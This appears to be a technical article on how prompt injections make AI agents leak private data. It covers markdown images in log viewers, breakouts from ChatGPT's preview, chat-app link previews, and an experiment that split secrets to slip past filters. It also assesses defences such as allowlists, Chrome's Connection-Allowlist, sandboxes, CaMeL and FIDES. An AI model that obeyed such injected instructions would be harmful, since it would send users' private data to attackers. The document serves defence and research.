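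Asking for confirmation works well when a user has just clicked a link, because they are present and know why they want the page. A user who leaves Deep Research running for half an hour may return to several questions about pages they have never heard of. For unattended work, the safer default is to refuse the address and continue with other sources, even if the report misses a useful page.

### Parts of ChatGPT without the check

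A check works only where developers have connected it. Rehberger considers this the main remaining practical risk, because some developers at OpenAI may not know the safeguard exists.

Data could leak through the online log viewer where companies that build assistants on OpenAI's models read past conversations. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows that the viewer displayed markdown images without checking their addresses. In the demonstration, a bank's assistant reviewed a customer's identity documents alongside web content that contained an injection. The model then wrote an image whose address included the customer's passport details and finances.

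A second model flagged the reply as malicious, and the bank's application didn't display it. But the flag prompted a developer to investigate. When the developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's viewer, the browser loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker.

A Content Security Policy in the bank's application would not have helped, because the policy doesn't apply to OpenAI's website. Removing images from replies or showing them as plain text would not have helped either, because the log still contained the original markup. PromptArmor notes that a reply with its image removed can look oddly empty, which may lead a user to mark it as bad and so send it for review. PromptArmor also found the same fault in OpenAI's previews for testing new agents and in a sample application that OpenAI gives developers to build on.

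PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025. Bugcrowd, the company that screens such reports for OpenAI, closed the report as not applicable on 4 December. OpenAI learned of the flaw only from PromptArmor's article. It then confirmed it and reopened the report on 22 January 2026, six days before publishing its rule for public addresses.

Later flaws involved ChatGPT's HTML preview, which turns code in a reply into a small working web page. The preview runs in a frame meant to isolate it from the rest of ChatGPT. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how code in a preview could break out of that frame and run in the main page. An attacker could put the code into a shared conversation and expose the private chats of anyone who opened the conversation's link while logged in.

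In this attack, the attacker's code read the chats directly, so it didn't need prompt injection. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) explains that the code could send the chats out through an image. A rule about which addresses an agent may load doesn't restrict a script that has taken over the page. ChatGPT's Content Security Policy should have stopped the script, but it permitted scripts from YouTube, and one of YouTube's functions could return code the attacker had chosen. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026 and paid a bounty of $5,000.

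The security firm Check Point found another fault in the preview, which affected even Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stricter security. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that specially prepared content could get around the mode's restrictions and leak chat data. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) writes in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* that the preview handled pop-up windows incorrectly and that OpenAI fixed the fault on 18 September. The attack required no clicks in ChatGPT's "classic" app.

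## Link previews in chat apps

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for URLs cover only what their own software loads. Many people now use agents through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, which often fetch links themselves to make previews. So a link that a manipulated agent posts can leak private data even if nobody clicks it.

### Who fetches the link

Suppose someone posts a link to a news article in a group chat. A preview then appears in four steps:

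1. The app recognises the address in the message.
2. A program requests that address, much as a browser would.
3. The program reads the page's title, its description and the address of a picture. Many pages keep these in tags that visitors don't see.
4. The program fetches the picture, and the app displays the result below the link.

The program that generates a link preview can run on the sender's device, the receiver's device or the app company's server. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), which two researchers produced in their spare time, compared how popular iOS and Android apps generate previews.

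| Who fetches the link | Apps in the 2020 comparison | What the linked site learns | What the app's company learns from the preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Threema, TikTok, WeChat, Signal with previews off | Nothing until someone taps the link | Nothing |
| The sender's device | iMessage, WhatsApp, Viber, Signal with previews on | The sender's IP address | Nothing |
| The receiver's device | Two apps whose names the researchers withheld | The receiver's IP address | Nothing |
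| The company's server | Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter, Zoom | That the company's server fetched the link | The link and some or all of what it leads to |

The researchers considered showing no preview the safest option. Among designs that show one, they preferred having the sender's device fetch the link and attach the finished preview to the message. The receiver's device then contacts no server for the preview, and the sender presumably trusts a link they chose to send.

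Fetching the preview on the receiver's device was the worst design, because a stranger could send a link to their own server and learn the receiver's approximate location as soon as the receiver looked at the message. One of the two apps that did this had fixed it by the time the researchers published, and the other was still working on a fix.

A company server hides both users' IP addresses, but it also downloads material that the sender meant for one person, such as a contract behind a private Dropbox link. Most companies limited these downloads to between 15 megabytes (Discord) and 50 megabytes (LinkedIn and Slack), which is enough for most documents. Instagram had no limit, and when the researchers sent a link to a 2.6-gigabyte file, several Facebook servers downloaded a total of 24.7 gigabytes. Facebook replied that this was working as intended. Slack said it kept previews for about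 30 minutes.

LINE's chats are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and receiver should be able to read them, but the app sent every link to a LINE server to create the preview. That server then passed both users' IP addresses to the linked site. After the researchers reported this, LINE stopped passing on the IP addresses and added instructions for turning previews off, but it kept creating previews on its server.

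### What changes when an agent posts

The 2020 comparison ranked the designs by who learns an IP address and who gets a copy of a document. These differences hardly matter if the link is a composed address, because the machine that makes the preview, like an image proxy, has to request the full address. The private data in the address therefore reaches the attacker in all three designs that fetch the link. The argument for fetching on the sender's device also fails, because it assumes that the sender trusts the link, and here the sender is a model that an attacker has manipulated.

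Defences in the agent's own chat window don't apply either. A Content Security Policy on the agent's website has no effect in Slack, and a filter that removes markdown images doesn't remove ordinary links.

Even if the agent's maker has secured every request its own software makes, the leak can happen in software made by another company or team, as with the messages that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sent to its own user.

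### Slack's settings for previews

By default, Slack expands links in messages from apps as well as from people. In August 2024, Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* described a test in which Johann Rehberger had a Slack app post a link to his own server, which then logged a visit from Slack's link-expanding program. If a prompt injection had made a chatbot add part of the conversation to that link, the server would have logged that text too.

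Developers of Slack apps can prevent this by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false in each message the app posts, as Rehberger advised. Slack then shows the link without fetching it. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a comment on Rehberger's article, Willison (2024) wrote that he had not thought of this kind of leak before, although he had been following prompt injection for two years. Many developers of Slack bots had probably missed it too.

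The model doesn't control these settings, but they apply to each message separately. If a developer later adds a second function that posts to Slack, such as a daily report, that function needs them too. Turning off previews prevents only the automatic leak, and data can still leak if a user clicks the link.

### Tests of agents and apps in 2026

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported the same problem in OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and instruct through chat apps. With OpenClaw's default settings for Telegram, a link in the agent's reply produced a preview request that carried the user's data. A single line in OpenClaw's configuration file turned previews off and stopped the requests.

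PromptArmor also set up a public site where people can test their own combination of agent and app. The site records whether a preview request arrives and what data it contains. Visitors can then report which agent and app they used, whether or not a request arrived. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the affected platforms.

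These reports can't show how common the problem is, because people choose whether to test and what to report. Each report also applies only to the settings the person had at the time. But a single recorded request proves that a combination previews links the agent writes, which is what its administrator needs to know.

OpenClaw has since changed its default for Slack but apparently not for Telegram. OpenClaw's *Slack* documentation page, from October 2026, lists link previews as off by default. Its *Telegram* page, which came with a version released in June 2026, lists them as on by default. An OpenClaw user who moves from Slack to Telegram could therefore lose this protection without changing anything else. The Slack page gives no default for the separate setting that controls media previews, so an administrator should set it explicitly.

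### Previews that carry an injection in

Besides leaking data, as in the cases so far, a preview can deliver an injection to the model. Some assistants fetch any link that appears in a conversation, even if the user only mentioned it, and give the model the page's title, description and text. The page's author writes all of these, including tags that human visitors never see.

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured the risk in their *Silent Egress* experiment. They used their own machines to run the agent, a server for the hostile pages, and a second server that acted as the attacker and recorded each request it received. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The agent could see an invented secret and had a tool for sending web requests.

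In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page. The researchers varied three things:

- **Where the instructions were:** in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link.
- **How the agent reached the page:** directly or through redirects.
- **How the model was supposed to send the secret:** whole or in four parts, with one request for each.

The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, though the paper's summary gives about 0.89. It received none in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the injections caused the requests. Redirects made almost no difference.

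In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked harmless and the data left only through the web request.

### Splitting the secret

Lan and colleagues split the secret across requests to test whether an attacker could avoid filters that inspect one request at a time. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 96.7% of runs when the secret was whole, but in only 26.3% when it was split. A four-character fragment of an access key can look like an ordinary technical value, so a filter that searches for complete keys would not detect it.

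Splitting also made the attack less reliable. Summed across the individual combinations, the attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs with a whole secret and 185 of 240 with a split one. Splitting required the model to keep track of several steps, which small models often fail to do.

It's therefore unclear how much of the drop to 26.3% comes from better concealment and how much from the model failing to follow the instructions. The number of runs in which all four parts arrived would help answer this, but the paper doesn't give it. The paper does report 15.8% for the first three requests together. This is lower than the figure for the first request alone, which is impossible under the paper's own definition, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

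### Which defences worked

The researchers then tested each defence 30 times against one version of the attack, which placed the instructions in the page's body, used no redirects and did not split the secret.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send a request | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
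| An instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| The tags and the instruction together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

In every allowlist test, the model tried to contact the attacker, and the software blocked the request because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. Splitting the secret would not have changed this, since each part would still have to go to an unlisted domain. Lan and colleagues note the usual weakness of allowlists, which is that attackers can go through permitted sites.

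The other zeros are less convincing. The paper calls the rules against suspicious addresses "redirect detection", but this test contained no redirects. The rules blocked numeric addresses and addresses with certain unusual domain endings or any of a few suspicious words, including "collect". The attacker's address in the experiment contained "collect", so the test was easy to pass.

Attempts to send a request fell to 23.3% with one content filter and to zero with the other. This is strange because the filters check a request only after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when something is monitoring for it, but they don't explain how the model would detect the monitoring. Without an explanation, these results are weak evidence for the filters. The researchers also didn't test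 the filters against a split secret, which was designed to evade them.

### What one small model cannot show

The 88% figure doesn't predict how often a current product leaks. The researchers deliberately made the attack easy. They put the secret directly in the model's context, used a system prompt that contained little more than the format for using tools, and gave the agent the page's raw text. They also tested only one small model, so the 480 runs measure that model's behaviour precisely but provide little evidence about other models.

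Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions better. They also call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple injections. Neither claim follows from the experiment, which included no stronger model. The *BrowseSafe++* results suggest that newer models are less vulnerable, at least to simple attacks.

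The defences' ranking probably holds for other models, because an allowlist doesn't depend on the model. But a better model might obey the instruction to ignore web content in nearly every run, which would make the gap between the instruction and the allowlist small.

### Who has to act

An assistant that reads links and also replies in a chat app needs both an allowlist for its tools and link previews turned off. In *Silent Egress*, the data left through the agent's own web tool, so turning off Slack's previews would not have stopped the leak. In the OpenClaw case, Telegram fetched the link, which an allowlist for the agent's tools would not have blocked.

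The agent's maker has the most to do. It can have the agent add a linked page's text to the model's context only when the user asks for the page, not whenever a user mentions the link. This doesn't help when the user does ask, as in the eBay experiment, so the maker also has to restrict the agent's web tool. For outgoing messages, it can turn previews off by default wherever the app permits this, as OpenClaw now does on Slack. A preview could safely remain if the agent has already fetched the article under its own address checks and the app lets a sender attach a title and picture. The agent's software could then supply both from its stored copy without causing a new request.

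These measures work only if the app offers a suitable setting. PromptArmor wants chat apps to give developers control over previews and to consider settings for individual chats or channels, so that a company could create channels that are safe for agents. A better default would be to make no previews for messages from bots unless the developer asks for them, which would also protect users of agents whose makers had never heard of the problem. The inconvenience would be small, since a developer whose bot posts news articles would only have to turn previews back on.

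Until then, the administrator who connects an agent to a chat app has to test the two together, because perhaps neither maker has. The administrator can have the agent post a link to a server whose log they can read, with no real data in the address, and see whether a request arrives before anyone clicks. They should do this for each app and repeat it after updates. If a request arrives and neither product has a setting to prevent it, the agent shouldn't have access to private data in that app.

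## Chrome's Connection Allowlists and network limits for tools and code

Many of the leaks in agent products used requests that the existing rule did not cover. Copilot's policy restricted images but allowed a font request, and Superhuman's image allowlist did not apply to its web search. A developer can close such gaps one at a time or block every connection except the few that a page or program needs. Google added the second approach to Chrome in 2026 as a header called Connection-Allowlist. Agent developers use the same idea for code sandboxes and browsing tools, and two research systems apply it to individual pieces of data.

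### One list for every connection

Websites could try the header on real visitors in Chrome 148 to 151, and Google shipped it in Chrome 152 in August 2026, as Chrome for Developers (2026) announced. As with Content Security Policy (CSP), the server sends the header with a page and the browser enforces it. But CSP has separate lists for images, fonts and other resource types, while the new header has one list for all of them. That list also covers navigation, WebRTC and DNS prefetching, which CSP mostly does not restrict.

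A page that displays charts might come with this header:

`Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://images.example/charts/*"); report-to=leaks`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Connection-Allowlist` | The browser blocks whatever the list does not permit. A variant ending in `-Report-Only` blocks nothing and only reports. |
| `( … )` | The complete list of permitted destinations. An empty list permits none. |
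| `response-origin` | The site that delivered the page. Without this entry, the page cannot contact its own server. |
| `"https://images.example/charts/*"` | Any address in one folder of one host. |
| `report-to=leaks` | The name of the place to which the browser reports blocked connections. A separate header gives its address. |

If a script on this page tries to load an image from `attacker.example`, connect to it or send the browser there, Chrome blocks the attempt because the host isn't on the list.

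Entries use a notation called URL Pattern, which can also describe the query string. CSP ignores the query string, so it can't permit one Google Analytics account without permitting them all. With the new header, a site could in principle permit only its own account, if the account number is in the address. However, the `*` in the example accepts any text, so a request to a composed address in that folder still reaches whoever runs `images.example`.

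Under the rules in West's *Connection Allowlists* proposal, the browser skips any entry in the header that it can't read, which only makes the list stricter. But if the developer forgets the parentheses, the browser finds no list and the page has no protection. Chrome shows such errors in its developer tools.

A strict list can also break things that users need. Some sites let people sign in through FedCM, a browser feature that uses an account they have with another company. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that sign-in may fail unless the site adds that company to its list. Links are a bigger problem for a chat assistant, because the list also covers navigation. Chrome's tests check that it blocks clicked links to unlisted sites, even links that open in a new tab. A short list is therefore impractical on the main page of an assistant that cites its sources. The header is much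 better suited to a separate frame that runs generated code, because such code rarely has to send the user to another site.

*Connection Allowlists* is an explanation of the proposal from WICG, a group where browser developers work on early ideas. It suggests a separate setting for navigation. Chromium's source code from early August 2026 has settings for redirects and WebRTC but none for navigation.

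### Why Google did not extend CSP

Mike West of Google, who edits both standards, gives three reasons for a new header.

CSP sorts requests by type, and West considers this the wrong way to prevent leaks because private data is just as exposed in a font request as in an image request. The Copilot font leak supports his view, since the policy's writer had to set a rule for fonts that was unrelated to where private data may go, and making that one rule too loose was enough to allow the leak.

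He also finds CSP's notation for hosts too limited, which makes headers long. This is the weakest of his reasons, since W3C could have improved the notation.

Finally, CSP doesn't cover every way a page can connect. W3C could have added the missing channels, but developers had argued for years about whether CSP was supposed to prevent leaks. A separate header meant only to prevent leaks settles the question, so the designers of any future browser feature that opens connections know that the allowlist has to cover it.

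The header limits where a malicious script can send data but doesn't stop the script from running, so it does not replace CSP. When a page has both, a request has to pass both. If the CSP permits `good.example` and `sketchy.example` but the allowlist permits only `good.example`, the browser will contact only `good.example`. The browser checks CSP first and stops if CSP blocks the request, as West explained to W3C's reviewers in June 2026.

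### Redirects

A redirect can bypass an allowlist. The browser sends a request to a permitted host, which responds with a different address to load instead. Because the permitted host sets that address, checking the first one does little to establish where the data will end up.

The draft starts by refusing every redirect, but West expects that many websites could not work with this. He lists three alternatives:

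| Rule | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check every new address against the list | A redirect works only if each stop is on the list, much as in CSP | The page can learn how another site treats this visitor |
| Let marked entries redirect anywhere | The developer names the hosts that may redirect | Those hosts decide where the data goes |
| Let marked entries redirect to listed addresses | Only named hosts may redirect, and only within the list | The developer has to know which hosts redirect, and where |

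The first rule has the same privacy drawback as CSP's abandoned `navigate-to` directive.

Chrome's developers chose a simpler design than any of these, with one setting for the whole list. According to the text of their change, reproduced in Mozilla's *Sync PR 58627*, `redirects=allow` lets a permitted address redirect anywhere, and `redirects=block` prevents it from redirecting at all. The change covered only navigation, with other requests to follow.

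Chrome 152 almost certainly blocks every redirect unless the developer specifies otherwise. The source code from August blocks redirects by default, and the tests in Mozilla's *Sync PR 59539* require them to fail by default even when a site redirects to itself, both for navigation and for requests by scripts. An earlier guide from Report URI, Helme's reporting service, implies that Chrome blocks only redirects to hosts that aren't on the list.

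This default is safe but inflexible. If a site needs a single redirect, for example during a payment, its developer has to permit redirects from every host on the list. An attacker can then send data out through any of those hosts that will redirect to an address the attacker chooses. The third rule in West's draft would have avoided this.

None of the rules stops an allowed service from relaying requests to other servers, so a Connection-Allowlist that permitted the Teams service used in EchoLeak would have failed as Microsoft's CSP did.

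WebRTC also has a single setting, because two browsers in a direct connection find each other during the call and a developer can't list their host names in advance. Chrome blocks WebRTC by default. When WebRTC is off, Chrome refuses to create the connection in the process that runs the page, and again in the separate process that handles network traffic in case an attacker has taken over the first one. For sites that use the header, this closes the channel that Sansec found in the attack on a car manufacturer's shop.

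### How data can still leave a restricted page

West acknowledges in the draft that the header's allowlist applies to one page, not to a whole website. If a script on a restricted page can reach another page of the same site with a looser list, it can send the data through that page. The other page might be the one that contains the script's frame or one that the script opens in a new window. West recommends running the restricted page in a sandbox that the browser treats as a separate site, so that the script can't control the other pages.

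Pages can also send each other messages through the browser function `postMessage`, which the header doesn't restrict because it involves no network connection. A sandboxed frame with an empty allowlist could therefore send private data to a page that is allowed to connect to any server. The developer of the receiving page has to make sure it doesn't forward the data it receives.

A service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser to handle requests for many of its pages, for example so that the site works offline. It has its own allowlist, which has to include everything that any of those pages needs, so one page with a long list makes the worker's list long too.

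The header also relies on host names, so if an attacker can make a permitted name lead to the wrong server, the browser will connect to that server. Listing only HTTPS addresses makes this much harder, because the server then has to prove that it is entitled to the name.

Microsoft is working on a related gap. A page can't send data to an unlisted host itself, but it may be able to pass the data to an embedded frame with a looser list. Maslen, in *Intent to Prototype*, proposes letting a page require an allowlist from the content it embeds. If the content doesn't accept the list, the browser doesn't load it. Anything nested inside content that accepts can make the list stricter but not looser. Maslen gave no release date, although Chromium's code from August already contains parts of the feature.

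The reports can also expose data. W3C's reviewers asked whether a malicious recipient could collect private data from the URLs of blocked requests. West (2026) replied that the site's own server sets where reports are sent, so an attacker would have to control that server's headers. That answers the question about attackers, but many companies send such reports to an outside service, and the browser leaves the path and query string in the reported URL. If a model has written part of an email into a blocked URL, the outside service receives that text. A company that handles sensitive data should collect these reports on its own server.

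West deliberately left covert signals out of the proposal, which fits Janc's earlier objection to using CSP against leaks. West promises only that the header covers connections the browser opens for a page, and a developer can check whether it does.

### Support from other browsers

Neither Mozilla nor Apple has taken a formal position. West asked both in late 2025 and had no formal reply by February 2026, though he had useful conversations with people connected to both companies. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) recorded "No signal" from either in March. The most recent report is from a weaker source, the security vendor CentralCSP. Its *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser* said around August that Firefox and Safari had not signalled support. Mozilla copies shared tests automatically, so the presence of Chrome's tests for the feature in its bug tracker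 isn't evidence of interest, and Firefox fails those tests.

Firefox and Safari ignore the header, so a site can use it as an extra layer of protection for Chrome users but still depends on CSP for everyone else.

The header exists largely because of agents. When the reviewers asked whether ordinary developers wanted it, West answered that most requests he hears come from people who want to isolate untrusted content generated by agents, and he named Microsoft and Google as interested in this use. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) also lists generated code first among the header's uses and gives Canvas in Google Sheets as an example. If a model has copied a customer list into a small program, the header lets the program display the list but stops it from sending the list to an outside server. West wrote in June that feedback during the trial was "relatively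 positive" and mostly consisted of requests for more features.

### Fenced frames

A page's Connection-Allowlist stays the same for as long as the page is open. Google had earlier designed a stricter arrangement in which a page gives up the network at a particular moment in exchange for access to private data.

This was an extension of fenced frames, which Google developed for Privacy Sandbox, its programme to replace third-party cookies. A fenced frame is a part of a page that can't exchange data freely with the page around it. A payment company, for example, might want its button in a shop to show the last four digits of the customer's card. Partitioned storage normally prevents this. With the extension, it would work as follows:

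1. The shop's page loads the payment button in a fenced frame.
2. The button downloads its pictures and code while it still has network access and knows nothing about the customer.
3. The button's code asks the browser to cut off its network access.
4. The browser then lets it read the stored card digits and display them.

The customer sees the digits, but the button can no longer send anyone information about which shop the customer is visiting. Every request happens before the private data is available, so no one has to judge whether a request contains it. This resembles loading all of an email's images before a model reads the mailbox.

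Google has since given up the project. On 17 October 2025, Privacy Sandbox (2025) still listed fenced frames among the features Google would continue to support. By March 2026, Privacy Sandbox listed them as due for deprecation and removal, and listed Fenced Storage Read, apparently Google's name for the extension, among the features Google would not launch.

Google is probably removing fenced frames for commercial rather than technical reasons. It decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome and is removing the advertising features that fenced frames were built to support, so their removal is not evidence that the design failed. Part of the design survives in the new header, because Chrome's developers modelled its WebRTC blocking on their earlier work for fenced frames.

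Few agents could follow the same order throughout a task, because an assistant often has to read an email to find out which page it needs. That order works better for programming, where most downloads come at the start. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex lets a setup script install software from the internet. Codex then removes the passwords and keys that only the script needed and starts the agent, by default without internet access.

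### Outbound rules for code sandboxes

Code that an agent runs outside a browser needs a different kind of network limit, because no browser enforces a header on it. A common design runs the code in a sandbox that blocks all direct connections and allows traffic only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested host against an allowlist. The code can't change or bypass the proxy unless it escapes the sandbox.

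Anthropic described such a sandbox for its programming agent Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). It restricts both files and the network, and Anthropic argues that each restriction depends on the other. A manipulated agent with free network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with free access to files could alter other programs on the computer and get network access through them. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless command. The remaining requests are more likely to get the user's attention.

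Redirects are easier to handle in the sandbox than in a browser. When a program follows a redirect, it opens a new connection, and the proxy checks the new host like any other. The privacy objection to checking each redirect hardly applies, because the sandbox doesn't normally contain the cookies that log the user in to other websites.

A proxy that can read only host names can't stop the sandbox from uploading files to an attacker's account on a permitted host, as was possible in Claude Cowork. To prevent this, the proxy has to control the account too. Anthropic does this in the web version of Claude Code for Git, the system programmers use to share code. The sandbox holds only a limited credential, and a proxy checks each request, including which branch of the project it would change, before adding the user's real GitHub key. Code in the sandbox therefore can't substitute an attacker's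 account. Rehberger had asked for the same protection for file uploads. But building such a check for each service takes much more work than adding a domain to a list.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's index of public addresses still allows a small leak, because the choice of page can reveal information. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026 for people and organisations at high risk of attack, closes that leak. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages instead of making live requests, so no browsing request leaves OpenAI's network.

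OpenAI also turned off features for which it couldn't give a firm guarantee. At launch, Lockdown Mode had no Deep Research or agent mode, and ChatGPT's answers did not display images from the web. Users give up current information and much of what makes an agent useful, so OpenAI said most people don't need the mode.

The mode doesn't stop injections, because a stored page can contain hidden instructions just as a live one can. A manipulated model may still give a wrong answer. The mode's protection against leaks also depends on every part of the product observing the restriction, and Check Point found that the HTML preview had not.

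### Following the data with CaMeL and FIDES

All of these limits apply to a whole page, sandbox or product, so once an agent has private data, they restrict every request, including those unrelated to that data. Two systems instead record where each piece of data came from and use that to decide whether to allow each request. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft presented FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

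Suppose a user has a job offer in a private file, `offer.txt`, and asks an agent to compare its pension terms with the rules on `pensions.example/rules`. The employer's recruiter wrote the file, and someone has hidden an instruction in it for the agent to open another web page whose address contains the salary.

CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program that supervises them:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the file. It writes a short program: read the file, open the pension page, compare the two texts, show the result.
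2. The supervising software runs this program line by line. When it reads the file, it labels the text with its source and with who may see it, in this case only the user.
3. It opens the pension page. The address comes from the user's request and contains nothing from the file, so the rules permit it.
4. A second model, which has no tools, reads both texts and writes the comparison. It may see the hidden instruction, but it can't open a page or add a step to the program.
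5. The software labels the comparison as private too, because it is partly based on the file, and shows it to the user.

The injected page visit never happens, because the planning model finished the plan before any model read the file. The labels matter when a plan uses data from the file in an address. For example, if the user had asked the agent to open a link mentioned in the offer, that link would carry the file's label, and CaMeL would refuse the request or ask the user, depending on the rule.

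FIDES lets the planning model decide each step after seeing the result of the last one, as most agents do:

1. The software labels every piece of data in two ways, by who may see it and by whether its source is trustworthy. The file is private and untrusted.
2. When the agent reads the file, the software puts the text into a variable, which works like a sealed envelope. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
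3. The model asks to open the pension page. It has seen nothing private or untrusted so far, so the software permits this. It stores the page's text in another variable.
4. The model gives both variables to a separate model without tools, which writes the comparison. The software labels the result and shows it to the user.
5. If the planning model instead opens the envelope and reads the file itself, the software marks the model's whole context as private and untrusted. It then refuses any further request to an outside page, because the file could have influenced the address.

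FIDES therefore doesn't have to detect the salary in an address, however the model disguises it. It also blocks requests for harmless pages after the model has read the file, because it can't distinguish them from requests that leak the salary. The agent has to make its outside requests before reading the file, or avoid reading the file directly.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the private text. For example, it may need to know whether the offer is full-time or part-time to find the right pension page. FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, and a developer can write a rule that accepts a leak this small. A choice between two pages reveals at most one bit, whereas a free-text answer could contain the salary. CaMeL has a related problem with programs that open a page only under some condition, or once for every item in a private list, because the number of requests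 then reveals something about the private data. Its stricter mode labels every step inside such a condition or loop as dependent on that data.

Both systems also have to control what happens to the final answer. The model without tools wrote the comparison after reading the hidden instruction, so the text could contain a markdown image with the salary in its address. If the chat window loads images, displaying the answer sends out the salary after all the tool checks have finished. The developer has to treat displaying an image as an outside request or show the answer in a window that loads nothing.

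### What the guarantees cost

The researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack cases. In the updated version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as many tokens in the median case, so it is slower and more expensive.

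With FIDES's rules switched on, none of the benchmark's injection attacks succeeded. The protected agent also completed fewer tasks than an unprotected one, partly because some tasks require actions the rules forbid, such as following instructions in an outsider's message. The results can't be used to rank the two systems, because the researchers used different models and wrote different rules.

A loss of seven percentage points is small for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how an attacker words an injection. But the loss would probably be larger in a company than in the benchmark, because the researchers wrote rules for a small, known set of tools, while a company has to decide who may see each document and which services may receive it. Labels that are too strict cause constant requests for approval, and labels that are too loose let data out, as a bad entry in a domain allowlist would.

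How much CaMeL or FIDES restricts an agent also depends heavily on its task. An agent that fills in forms from company records can follow a plan that a model wrote in advance. A research assistant reads one page to find out what to look up next, and if it has also read the user's private files, CaMeL or FIDES will often stop it. Such an assistant could do the open-web research in a session without access to those files, then pass its findings to a second session that has the files but no network access.
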